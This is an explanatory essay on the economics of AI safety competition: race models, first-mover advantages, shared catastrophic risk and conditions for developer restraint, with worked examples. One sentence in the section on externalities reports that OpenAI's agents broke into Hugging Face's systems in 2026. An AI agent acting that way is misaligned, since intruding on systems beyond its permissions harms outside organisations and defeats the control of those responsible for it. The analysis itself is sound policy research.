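# Commercial incentives for AI developers to share capabilities with rivals or tolerate their unsafe products

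## What it means to share capabilities with a rival or tolerate its unsafe product

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train AI models at or near the highest capability of the time. They sell similar products to the same customers, and some also hold shares in a competitor or rent computers from one. Their commercial interests affect two decisions that matter for public safety. The first is whether to share capabilities, which means letting a competitor use or learn from their models, methods, findings or computing power. The second is whether to tolerate a competitor's unsafe deployment, which means matching its weaker safeguards, staying silent about them, or continuing to fund or supply the competitor.

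A developer has commercial reasons both to share a capability with a rival and to withhold it. The rival may pay well for it, but selling it gives up a lead and may lose the developer customers later. When a product is unsafe, commercial incentives mostly favour tolerating it. A developer that tests a model for another three months pays wages during that time without selling the model, while a competitor that skipped the tests is already signing contracts. Criticising that competitor in public brings in no revenue, and a cloud provider that cuts off an unsafe customer loses that customer's payments.

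Sharing capabilities with a rival and tolerating its unsafe product are separate decisions, though people often call both "cooperation". *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) uses the word more narrowly. AI companies cooperate if they maintain an acceptable level of investment in responsible development, and a company that fails to do so defects. They can still compete on research, so a developer may cooperate or defect in this sense whether or not it shares its capabilities. The two decisions do influence each other. Askell and colleagues expected close front-runners to find cooperation harder, because each has more to gain from cutting corners while the other is careful, and sharing capabilities is one of the things that brings rivals close.

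### Four forms of capability sharing

The most complete way for a developer to share a model's capabilities is to release it with open weights. The weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts, and they hold the model's abilities. Once they are published, anyone can run the model and alter it, including by removing its safeguards, and the developer cannot take the release back.

With paid access, the developer keeps the weights on its own computers and sells the model's answers. It can filter dangerous requests and close a customer's account. But a competitor with an account can collect the answers and train its own model on them, a technique called distillation. Closing the account does not recover the answers already collected.

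Developers also publish or license methods, such as a way to train a model with fewer chips. The rival still has to build its own product using the method. Renting chips teaches a rival nothing new, but lets it train and run larger models than it otherwise could. For example, Anthropic has committed to paying SpaceX about $1.25 billion a month for computing power, according to the website The State of AI.

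AI developers learn a good deal from competitors that never agreed to share anything. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* (2026) compares Chinese developers to cyclists who ride close behind a leader to reduce wind resistance. They distil American models, adopt efficiency gains that American companies have already proven, read blog posts about promising techniques, and pick up ideas from San Francisco house parties. The article estimates that they are six to seven months behind the United States and would be 13 to 14 months behind without these channels. This is one analyst's estimate and it combines many channels, but if it is even roughly right, a developer controls only part of what its rivals learn from it.

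### Three forms of tolerance

In July 2019 OpenAI, where Askell, Brundage and Hadfield then worked, published a companion piece, *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety*. In its hypothetical example, a company has an image-recognition model that performs very well, but its engineers have not adequately checked how the model behaves in the real world. The company fears that competitors will reach the market first, so it releases the model anyway, hoping its limited in-house tests are enough.

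A competitor that knows a company has shortened its safety tests can tolerate the lapse in three ways. It can shorten its own tests, or it can keep them as they are and say nothing. If it has invested in the company or rents servers to it, it can also carry on as before and collect its share of the proceeds. Only the first makes the competitor's own product less safe. OpenAI recommended that companies instead report violations of safety standards, commend those that keep to the standards and reproach those that do not.

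A company can tolerate a rival's unsafe product only if it knows the product is unsafe, and often it doesn't. Askell and colleagues conceded that outsiders may be unable to tell whether a company is keeping to an agreement, and that a company may neglect safety unintentionally because it failed to foresee the consequences.

### Why safety methods are hard to separate from capabilities

Sharing a safety method does not necessarily strengthen a rival's product. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic designs of a device that prevents unauthorised nuclear detonation. The device was simple enough to describe without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025, *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*).

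*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists things AI developers could exchange, including joint testing of models, reports of accidents and near misses, methods of alignment (getting a model to behave as its developers intend), computing power for safety work, and agreements to pause when a model crosses a danger threshold. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are already planning a joint body to set safety standards, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026).

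Some items on Felstead's list would also help a rival commercially. Chips that run safety tests can also train products. Alignment methods can help too, because a technique that makes a model safer may also make it perform better, an effect Bucknall and colleagues call "capability externalities". Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training steers the model towards the answers they prefer. The resulting model follows its users' wishes more closely, and customers will pay for that. Bucknall and colleagues wrote about rival states, but a market leader has the same two worries they describe, that joint safety work will advance everyone's capabilities and that it will help the follower catch up.

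Benchmark scores further blur the line between safety and capabilities. *Safetywashing* (2024) found that around half of the safety benchmarks it covered correlated with both general capability and the computing power used in training. The correlation was strong for alignment and truthfulness scores and much weaker for bias scores, while more capable models did worse on measures of weaponisation risk. The models it tested are now old, but the problem is general. A developer that shares a method and cites an improved safety score may have shared a way to make models more capable.

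The information outsiders need to judge a model can also be commercially valuable. Askell and colleagues remarked in 2019 that code, data and research ideas are hard to disentangle from a company's product plans. The same problem came up in October 2026, when Anthropic gave six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, roughly the access its own risk assessors have, but withheld the model's architecture. A person familiar with such negotiations told Reuters, in a story NDTV ran as *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, that information relevant to a model's risks may also be what the company regards as crucial intellectual property. OpenAI's outside assessors can receive source code, training data and saved copies of models, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* (2026). METR and its peers do not sell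 competing models, but a rival with the same files would be well on the way to a copy. What the recipient could build with the material is therefore a better guide to whether a company is sharing capabilities than whether the company calls it safety research.

### Why release can pay the firm and harm everyone else

An externality is a cost or benefit of a decision that falls on people other than the decision-maker. Askell and colleagues illustrate it with a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagen vehicles over a possible brake fault. Bad brakes endanger the driver, who may buy a different car next time, but also pedestrians, who were never Volkswagen's customers. AI has now harmed outsiders too. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company.

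Developers bear some of the losses from their own accidents. California has sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general alleges that the company's culture puts growth ahead of safety. An analyst quoted in Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* (2026) says an AI failure would hurt investors through legal liability, tighter regulation, slower deployment and lost trust among business customers. Competition can also reward safety, because a model that fails less often is a better product. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) accepts this for many kinds of accident but not for catastrophes, which are so rare and uncertain that guarding against them wins few customers.

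There is also a ceiling on what a company can lose. Askell and colleagues note that if a firm's expected cost from a catastrophe stops at its ability to pay, the firm will probably give catastrophes too little weight. An invented example shows by how much. Suppose that releasing a model three months early earns a firm $2 billion and adds 0.1 percentage points to the chance of an accident that would cost society $5 trillion. The firm can lose at most its own value, $1 trillion. (That value is realistic: investors put Anthropic at $965 billion in 2026, according to Futurum Group's *Will Anthropic's Draft S-1 Ignite a New Phase* (2026).) Then:

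- the firm's expected loss is 0.001 × $1 trillion = $1 billion, which is less than the $2 billion it earns;
- society's expected loss is 0.001 × $5 trillion = $5 billion, which is more.

Releasing the model is profitable for the firm but leaves society an expected $3 billion worse off, even if the firm's $2 billion counts in full as a gain to society. The firm breaks even at an added risk of 0.2 percentage points and society at 0.04. Anywhere between those figures, a profit-seeking firm will release a model that society would want it to hold back. This happens even though the executives in this example have the probabilities right and count every dollar their own company could lose.

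### What a competitor adds

The $2 billion in the example is a first-mover advantage, the extra profit or market share that goes to whoever releases first. Askell and colleagues suggest that it may arise because early customers find it inconvenient to switch and because the first company can secure scarce chips, data and researchers. They also warn that the advantage may be weak or absent in AI, which would give companies less reason to hurry. A later entrant can copy the leader's research at little cost and knows more about the market and the rules, and some business scholars think late entrants often do better.

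Suppose the advantage is real, and that two firms like the one above each choose between waiting and releasing early. The early firm takes its $2 billion from the customers of the one that waits. If both release early, neither gains customers, and each still carries its own expected accident loss of $1 billion. One firm's expected result is then:

| | Rival waits | Rival releases early |
|---|---|---|
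| **Firm waits** | 0 | −$2 billion |
| **Firm releases early** | +$1 billion | −$1 billion |

Whatever the rival does, the firm does $1 billion better by releasing early than by waiting. The rival faces the same figures, so both release early and each expects to lose $1 billion, when both could have had zero by waiting. This is a prisoner's dilemma, named after two suspects who each do better by confessing, whatever the other does, although both would do better if neither confessed. The public's expected loss is about $10 billion.

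*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) applies this reasoning to AI directly. If competitors hold back, a developer that advances may capture the whole market; if they advance, a developer that holds back may lose its place for good. The argument depends on a very large first-mover advantage, which is the assumption Askell and colleagues were careful not to take for granted. Their own condition is looser. Let *p* be the probability that the rival will be careful, and let *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* be the firm's results when both are careful, when only the firm is, when only the rival is, and when neither is. The firm should be careful if

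*p·a* + (1 − *p*)·*b* > *p·c* + (1 − *p*)·*d*.

With the figures in the table, this condition never holds, however much the firm trusts its rival. But suppose customers and regulators punish a firm that releases early alone, costing it $1.5 billion, and punish neither firm if both release early. Then *c* falls from +$1 billion to −$0.5 billion, and waiting pays if the firm is more than two-thirds sure that its rival will wait too. Trust now matters, and so does criticism, because a competitor that stays silent about a lapse helps to remove the punishment, even if its own product is as safe as before.

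Developers face the choice again with every model, so they can reward restraint and retaliate against carelessness, and Askell and colleagues thought this made cooperation easier than a single round suggests. Many people inside the companies nonetheless describe something close to the dilemma. In the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), 1,386 employees of frontier developers wrote that each company is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued at the end of November that only a legal mandate could "ensure universal compliance", according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios article. Such statements are evidence of what developers believe about one another, but they do not establish that the actual payoffs match the dilemma. Still, a developer that expects its rivals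 to rush has a reason to rush, even if that expectation is wrong.

There are four main views of where these incentives lead. The most pessimistic is that competition lowers every developer's safety standards. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) summarizes an earlier model by Armstrong and colleagues in which the value of arriving first can weaken the incentive to be safe. A second view is that self-interest can make rivals careful, since a disaster that ended every firm's profits would hurt them all. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies this possibility. A third is that developers should share capabilities or profits with their rivals, so that coming second is less of a loss and nobody needs to race so hard. Others, including Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission, suspect that safety cooperation mostly serves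 the market leaders. Ferguson said that regulation combined with an antitrust exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* (2026).

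## The view that competition lowers every developer's safety standards

Four models support the view that competition lowers every developer's safety standards. In these models, every developer understands the risk and would prefer a safer industry, but still cuts its safety work because of what its rivals do or might do. The models reach this result in different ways and differ on some important points, including whether an extra competitor makes the problem worse.

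### How a narrow lead makes the leader less careful

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, which measures how good it is at building AI, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

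Each team values its own working AI at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's working AI at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the rival. At *e* = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Between companies, enmity is largely financial. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which applies the model to firms, notes that a firm may prefer a rival's victory to a disaster if the first-mover advantage is weak or if the disaster threatens the wider economy. If a firm would still get 60% of the value of winning when its rival won, its enmity is 0.4.

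Suppose two teams know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by *D*. To win, the follower has to choose a safety level lower than the leader's by more than *D*. If the leader chooses *s*, the follower can expect:

- just under *s* − *D* if it cuts its safety far enough to win;
- (1 − *e*)·*s* if it lets the leader win.

Cutting pays if *s* − *D* > (1 − *e*)·*s*, which simplifies to *s* > *D*/*e*. The leader can therefore be as safe as *D*/*e* (or 1, if *D*/*e* is larger than 1) without giving the follower a reason to overtake. With a lead of 0.2:

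| Enmity | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0% |

In the middle row, if the leader chose a safety level of 0.8, the follower could win by dropping to just under 0.6. Winning that way would be worth almost 0.6 to the follower, while letting the leader win would be worth only 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. If the leader chooses 0.5 instead, both options are worth 0.3 to the follower, and it doesn't try to overtake. The follower never overtakes in this model, but the leader gives up half its safety to prevent it from doing so.

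The size of the lead matters as much as enmity. If the leader in the middle row halves its lead to 0.1 by sharing a capability, its safety falls from 0.5 to 0.25, unless sharing also halves the enmity. Armstrong and colleagues list sharing technologies among the ways to reduce enmity, so in their model sharing could make the race either safer or more dangerous.

Extra teams usually make things worse, because the top two are then likely to be closer together. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and every team knows all of them, the paper's formula gives these chances of disaster:

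| | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| **Enmity 1** | 67% | 83% |
| **Enmity 0.5** | 42% | 67% |

This leaves every team worse off. With two teams at full enmity, each can expect a payoff of about 0.17 before it learns who is ahead, compared with 0.5 if both had committed to total safety.

Surprisingly, the race is more dangerous when the two teams know how capable they are. If neither team knows anyone's capability, including its own, the chance of disaster at full enmity falls from 67% to 50%, and at an enmity of 0.5 it falls to zero. A team that can't tell how far behind it is doesn't know how much safety it would have to give up to win. Frontier developers publish benchmark scores and customers compare their models daily, so these developers are probably closer to the case with full information.

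### Why more firms can mean more speed

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of mental work. Each firm divides a budget between speed, which raises its chance of building AGI first, and safety, which lowers the chance of "doom" but delays AGI.

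When more firms share the same total resources, they spend a larger fraction of them on speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe. Intuitively, a firm with no competitors gains from speed only by collecting the prize earlier, whereas a firm with competitors also becomes more likely to win it. Spending money on safety instead of speed therefore reduces the second firm's chance of winning.

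Below a critical market size, AGI is worth building for firms even after accounting for the risk. Above it, they race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. Dziuda explained in an account by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

Suppose, for illustration, that a safe AGI is worth +10 to the winner, a catastrophe is worth −30 to everyone, and the risk of catastrophe is 30%. Building AGI is then worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 30 = −2, so a firm with no rivals would not build it and would get 0. Now suppose a rival is going to build it anyway.

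- If the firm stays out, it expects −0.3 × 30 = −9.
- If it joins and has an even chance of winning, it expects 0.5 × 0.7 × 10 − 9 = −5.5.

So the firm joins the race, even though both firms would be better off if neither built AGI. It would join even if its own entry made the race more dangerous, as long as the risk stayed below 40%.

The outcome in this example depends heavily on the catastrophe reaching bystanders. *To regulate or not* (2019), another model of an AI race, assumes that only the developer that behaves unsafely bears the risk. If that were true in the example, the firm would lose nothing by staying out, so it would stay out.

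In this model, if one firm credibly commits to spending more on safety, its competitors slow down too because they have less need to hurry, and all of them can end up better off. In a prisoner's dilemma, a promise from one side would change nothing. The competitors do have to believe the promise, because a firm that slows down when its rival doesn't is likely to lose.

The model could also explain why some executives warn about AI and ask for regulation while still investing billions. In UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Bueno de Mesquita said that firms may support common rules because such rules reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up. Executives might also have other reasons to ask for these rules.

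Limiting the firms' computing power would not always help. More resources for each firm always bring AGI closer, but they raise the risk of doom only when the number of competitors is above a critical level. Below that level they lower the risk, because a better-funded firm can spend more on safety as well as on speed. Dziuda therefore suggested limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. The researchers also see merit in a government project that puts safety before speed, because private firms would respond by becoming more cautious themselves.

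### When the most reckless developer sets the standard

A year earlier, Polborn had studied a different kind of race in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025). Every firm in this race gets a product to market and chooses how tightly to restrict it. Looser restrictions make the product stronger, but past some unknown point they cause a catastrophe that hits everyone. A single product is enough to cause it, so the risk depends only on the loosest restrictions that any firm chooses.

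A firm that is stricter than its loosest rival gives up sales without reducing the danger, which the rival has already created. The firm can loosen its own restrictions to the rival's level without adding to that danger, so every firm ends up at that level. This is an especially strong reason to match a rival's weaker safeguards because it applies even to firms that fear a catastrophe much more than the others do.

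The firms can hold a given safety standard only if the one that values winning most would not gain by loosening it further, because the others would follow. Polborn illustrates the willingness to take such risks with Arthur Compton, a leader of the American atomic bomb project. When Compton heard that the bomb might set the ocean alight, he thought accepting Nazi rule was better than running the risk. He later decided that a chance of up to about three in a million was acceptable, and the work went on after a calculation put the chance slightly below that. Polborn calls the precision of this figure "pure fantasy".

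Firms take more risk when a slightly stronger product gives them a larger advantage in the market. In Polborn's numerical example, winning is worth only a tenth of what a firm loses in a catastrophe, and the risk of catastrophe rises in proportion as firms loosen restrictions. If a product 1% stronger than its rival has about 3% better odds of winning, two firms run a 7% chance of catastrophe. If the same 1% gives about 35% better odds, the chance is 42%. Each firm's expected loss in that second case is 39% of what it would lose in a catastrophe, whereas each could have expected a gain of 5% of that amount if both had stayed at the safe level.

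In this model, the risk is highest with two firms. In the 42% example, the chance of catastrophe falls to 32% with five firms and 21% with ten. With more rivals, a small increase in strength is less likely to make a firm the winner, but a catastrophe would harm it just as much. Armstrong and colleagues also found that extra teams reduce the danger when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal, because the winner is then less likely to be a weak team taking risks. The models therefore support the claim that having a rival makes a developer less careful more strongly than the claim that five rivals are worse than two.

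If all its rivals have dropped every restriction, a firm gains nothing by keeping its own, so it is always possible for every firm to end up completely reckless. Polborn notes that firms can avoid this outcome if they choose in turn and each sees what the last one did. They can't avoid it this way if they can't observe one another's safeguards, which is some reason to value outside inspection, even though Armstrong and colleagues found that knowledge of capabilities can be harmful.

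### Release now, test first, or let the rival find out

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models when two firms release products that may be unsafe. In the first of two periods, each firm can release its product or keep it back for testing, which finds only some of the unsafe products. A safe product earns money, while an unsafe one causes a catastrophe for which the firm pays part of the cost. Release shows everyone whether the product was safe, and the firm can then withdraw an unsafe one without further harm.

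The two products are similar, so if one is unsafe, the other is more likely to be unsafe too. A firm that releases a safe product alone in the first period keeps more than half the market when its rival enters in the second.

The conditions for a race are simplest when tests catch every unsafe product. Early release then teaches the firms nothing that tests wouldn't. If it also loses money on average, the firms would make the most profit together by both waiting. But each firm also considers what it could gain by going first. When both periods count equally, this gain is the probability that both products are safe, multiplied by the share of the market above one half that the first firm keeps. There are three possible results:

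- If the gain is larger than the expected loss from releasing early alone, each firm releases early whatever the other does. Choi and colleagues call this a race to the bottom.
- If the gain is between half of that loss and all of it, each firm releases early only if it expects the other to. They call this a race driven by "fear of missing out".
- If the gain is less than half the loss, both firms wait.

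Two firms that release together split the market, so each bears half the expected loss and has less to lose from being reckless than if it released alone.

Suppose each product has an 11% chance of being unsafe and an accident costs a firm nine times what a safe product earns in one period without competition. Releasing early alone then loses 0.10 on average in the first period (0.89 − 0.11 × 9). With a moderate correlation of 0.5 between the two products' risks, the chance that both are safe is 84%. One firm's expected profit over the two periods is:

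| Share the first firm keeps | Both wait | Both release early | Releases early alone | Waits while rival releases | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.30 | Both release early |
| 60% | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.39 | Depends on expectations |
| 55% | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.43 | Both wait |

The first row is a prisoner's dilemma. An agreement to wait would need enforcement, since each firm earns more by breaking it. In the second row, a firm earns more by waiting if its rival also waits (0.47 against 0.45), so a believable assurance would be enough without enforcement. But if each firm expects the other to release, both release, and neither can tell from its results that the fear was unnecessary. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* likewise finds that racing and restraint can both be stable when the risk is neither very low nor very high.

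Similar products make a race more likely. If one is safe, the other probably is too, so the firms are more likely to compete later and a head start is worth more. Choi and colleagues recommend public support for open-weight models because cheap alternatives reduce the first-mover advantage. But if many developers build on the same weights, or distil the same rival's model, their products become more alike, so sharing capabilities could also make a race more likely. It is unclear from Choi and colleagues' model which effect would be larger in practice.

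The opposite failure arises when tests are weaker and a rival's experience is a good guide to one's own product, so each firm wants the other to release first. Suppose the two products are either both safe or both unsafe, the chance that they are unsafe is 15%, tests miss a quarter of unsafe products, and the first firm to release keeps 60% of the market. Accident costs are as before. Each firm expects 0.18 if both release early and 0.13 if both wait, so they would do better to release. But if only one releases early, it expects just 0.01, while the firm that waits expects 0.34. Both therefore wait, and neither gets to learn from the other's early release.

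This costs the firms money but may benefit the public. Choi and colleagues show that society is best off if neither firm releases early, provided that a catastrophe would do enough harm to society and the second period does not count for much more than the first. They call the firms' hesitation "insufficient entry" relative to the level that would maximize the firms' combined profit. So for catastrophic risks, competition does not always push release dates in the harmful direction. A race is most likely where the first-mover advantage is large and the chance of an unsafe product is not too high. If that chance is high enough, neither firm releases early even under competition.

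### Is being first worth that much?

All four models depend on a substantial reward for being first or strongest. Choi and colleagues give several reasons to expect one in AI. Users' questions and corrections help a developer improve its model, which attracts more users. A better model can help its developer's programmers build the next one sooner. And an AI assistant that has learned a customer's habits is harder to replace.

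The objection is that such advantages may be small or short-lived. Choi and colleagues cite work by Hagiu and Wright, who argue that user data gives less of an advantage when rivals can obtain similar data or when more data soon stops improving the model much. Followers also copy the leader, which shortens any lead. In the table above, the race disappears when the share the first firm keeps falls from 70% to 55%, so a modest error in estimating the advantage could reverse the prediction.

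Someone who expects a race can reply that past software markets are a poor guide to AGI, whose first owner might gain far more than a larger share of the chatbot market. This reply has some merit, because a firm's behaviour depends on what it expects to gain. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues assume only that firms believe being first is enormously valuable. Firms that are wrong about this may find out only after they have raced.

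Some models also exaggerate how much a small lead matters. In the version by Armstrong and colleagues in which everyone knows all the capabilities, the slightest advantage in score wins the race. *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible* objects that unrealistic assumptions of this kind drive the results of simple race models. The assumption makes a large difference in Polborn's figures, where the chance of catastrophe with two firms was 42% when a small advantage was nearly decisive and 7% when it was not. Competition still made the firms less safe in the second case, but by much less.

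### Does safety really slow a developer down?

The other shared assumption is that a developer must give up speed, strength or sales to be safe. Armstrong and colleagues subtract safety from capability. In *To regulate or not*, safe development costs more and takes longer. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a model of two states racing to AGI, goes further and assumes that an AGI deployed without any safety research is almost certain to be misaligned.

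The assumption is wrong for safety work that also makes a model easier to sell, such as training on people's ratings. Even when safety work does set a developer back, the loss may be small compared with the differences in skill between developers. If capabilities in the model by Armstrong and colleagues range from 0 to 5 instead of 0 to 1, precautions have relatively little effect on a team's position, and the chance of disaster with two teams at full enmity drops from 67% to 19%.

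But many safeguards have drawbacks that customers would notice. Longer testing delays a release, and a filter that blocks dangerous requests will also refuse some harmless ones. Choi and colleagues quote Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher who resigned from Anthropic in February 2026 and wrote that people there "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most". This is one person's account, and Sharma doesn't say that the pressure came from competitors, but it suggests that the conflict exists even at a company with a reputation for caution. The models are most convincing about safeguards with such drawbacks, and much less so about safety work that also improves the product.

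## The view that self-interest can make rival developers careful

A developer that cares only about profit still has reasons to be careful. Customers pay more for a system that works reliably. An accident at one company can bring regulation and distrust on the whole industry, and a large enough catastrophe would end every developer's profits, whoever caused it. On this view, developers may hold back and press their rivals to do the same, even if no law requires it.

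### Customers who pay for reliability

Businesses lose money when they build on unreliable AI models. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) gives the example of a travel agency whose chatbot offers unqualified legal advice about cancelling a booking. The agency's reputation suffers, so it will pay more for a model that makes fewer such mistakes.

In Tsoy's model, one developer sells access to its AI to several competing businesses. Using the AI cuts their production costs but also causes accidents, which become rarer with more safety training. The developer does its safety training first, which benefits every business, and then bargains with each one over the fee. Each business can then add its own safety training and decides how much to produce.

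The businesses invest more in safety than would maximize the industry's total profit, because having fewer accidents lowers a business's costs and lets it take sales from its competitors. Under Tsoy's formulas, when five businesses sell close substitutes (0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1), a small cut in accident costs is worth 3.7 times as much to the business that achieves it as to the whole industry.

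The developer has a weaker incentive because it earns money from safety only through higher fees, and bargaining leaves part of the benefit with its customers. Suppose it charges a subscription and captures half the benefit, and the usefulness of its safety data grows with the square root of the amount. If its customers also do some training, the developer will do only a quarter of the safety training that would maximize industry profit.

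Frontier developers are in the same position as this provider, not its competing customers. Tsoy also sketches a market with several providers, where competition lowers their fees but leaves safety investment unchanged. So the pressure that makes the travel agencies careful does not apply to the developers.

Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risk, which customers probably could not do much to reduce. A business that uses a model a million times a month will soon notice if one answer in 10,000 is wrong. But it can't distinguish a developer with a 0.1% yearly chance of causing a catastrophe from one with a 0.2% chance. After ten years, the first has a 99% chance of having caused no catastrophe, and the second has a 98% chance. Even a customer who knew the difference would pay little more for the safer model, because most of the harm would fall on other people.

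### When one accident hurts the whole industry

When Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in 2026, it had to list the risks to investors. One was that "a significant safety incident involving any frontier AI could trigger broad reputational damage", as quoted in Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Anthropic expected public backlash and sweeping regulation to follow such an incident, even if its own models had not caused it. Nuclear and chemical companies have had the same worry about their competitors. Anthropic also warned that other developers may not adopt similar safety measures, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.

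A developer that would lose business from a rival's accident gains from that rival's safety work. Suppose an accident at any of four developers would cost each of them $20 billion in lost business. Cutting one developer's chance of an accident by 5 percentage points is then worth $1 billion to each of the four. If the work costs $2 billion, the developer won't do it alone, although the four together would gain $4 billion. The other three could profitably help by sharing safety methods or paying for inspections, but each would rather let the other two pay.

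The incentive is weaker if the public blames only the company responsible, because its rivals may then pick up its customers. But if the public blames all developers, one that publicly criticizes a competitor's lapse may bring on the distrust and regulation it fears, so it has reason to warn the competitor in private and say nothing in public.

### When rivals fear the same catastrophe

In the races described earlier, each firm chose once how careful to be. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* describes two firms that watch each other and can change their development speed at any time, from zero (a pause) to one (full speed). A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and public institutions, rises at a fixed speed *g*, slower than full speed. There is no risk while the more capable model is at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster can happen at any moment, and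 the risk either stays constant or grows as the model gets further above the threshold. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

A firm's own capability raises its profit at rate *α*, and its rival's capability lowers that profit at a smaller rate *β*. Only the leader's capability determines the danger, so a follower can race to catch up without adding any risk. So when the leader restrains itself by slowing to the speed at which the threshold moves, its rival catches up, and the two then advance together.

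The outcome depends on the effective hazard *λ*. This is the constant rate of disaster that would make racing as costly as it is under the actual risk, which may change over time. In an equilibrium, neither firm can do better by changing only its own plan.

- If *λ* < (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), racing is an equilibrium and lasting restraint is not.
- If *λ* is between (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) and (1 − *g*)*α*, both racing and restraint are equilibria.
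- If *λ* > (1 − *g*)*α*, restraint is an equilibrium, and racing whatever the circumstances is not.

The lower limit is the profit growth that both firms give up by slowing down together, and the upper limit is the growth that a leader gives up by slowing down alone. Slowing down is worthwhile only if the yearly risk of disaster is higher than the yearly growth given up.

One of the paper's examples has a leader that starts at the threshold with a small lead. Let one unit of the model's time be 20 years. The firms then discount future profits at 15% a year, and their profits grow by 5% a year if both race and by 2.5% if both keep to the threshold. A leader that slows down alone loses 5 percentage points of growth. The effective hazard is 4.5% a year, which is between the limits of 2.5% and 5%. The leader can expect:

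| What happens | Value to the leader, in years of its current profit |
|---|---|
| Both firms race | 6.90 |
| Leader slows for four years until the rival catches up, then both race | 6.79 |
| Leader slows for four years until the rival catches up, then both keep to the threshold | 7.40 |

The leader should slow down only if it expects its rival to stop racing once they are level. So the same firm, facing the same danger, might race or hold back depending on what it believes about its rival.

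Anthropic's public position is weak evidence that the industry is in the middle range. Its chief executive has called for the industry to slow down, but the commentator thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's filing as a refusal to slow down alone. This position fits the middle range, but a company that never intended to slow down could also take it.

Firms can also sustain restraint by agreeing that both will keep to the threshold, but that if either speeds up, both will race permanently. In the middle range, this works if both earn more at the threshold than in a race. But cooperation is not always safe, because under some conditions the firms can earn even more by taking turns to develop beyond the threshold.

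#### What makes restraint easier

Faster safety work makes restraint easier, because the firms lose less growth by keeping to the threshold. With the same profit figures and a constant hazard above the threshold, the limits are:

| Speed of safety work, as a share of full development speed | Lasting restraint is possible from a yearly hazard of | Unconditional racing is ruled out above |
|---|---|---|
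| 25% | 3.75% | 7.5% |
| 50% | 2.5% | 5% |
| 80% | 1% | 2% |

If the hazard instead starts at zero and rises gradually above the threshold, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety work is almost as fast as development.

A higher hazard favours restraint. Patience also favours restraint if the hazard grows during the race, because an impatient firm gives little weight to the later, more dangerous years. If the hazard is constant, the discount rate does not affect the limits. A leader whose model is already far above the threshold keeps racing, because pausing would sacrifice a lot of growth and the existing model would remain dangerous until safety caught up.

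Hidden capabilities make restraint harder. In an extension of the model, a firm deploys a new capability after a fixed lag, and only then does the capability become visible, profitable and dangerous. The firm can use the lag to build a lead before its rival responds. Restraint fails at any lag if the hazard is below the lower limit, and can survive any lag if the hazard is above the upper limit. Between the limits, it survives only if the lag is short enough. For the profit figures above and a constant hazard, the paper's formula gives a maximum lag of about 12 years when the hazard is 4.5% a year, but only about 10 months when it is 2.75%. Secrecy therefore matters most when restraint is only slightly more profitable than racing. Outside evaluators with access to internal models, such as METR's staff at Anthropic, could shorten the lag, but a race remains possible at any lag, however high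 the hazard.

#### How dangerous AI would have to be

The model's condition for restraint is hard for fast-growing companies to meet. Anthropic's revenue grew by 45% in the third quarter of 2026, according to thezvi. If slowing down together would reduce such firms' annual profit growth by 20 percentage points, the risk of disaster would have to exceed 20% a year before restraint was in their interest. The model assumes that this growth would continue forever, so the real threshold is probably lower, but it could still be far higher than the public would accept. In the example with safety work at half of full speed, lasting restraint is impossible at a constant hazard of 2% a year, even though racing at that hazard gives a 50% chance of disaster within 35 years.

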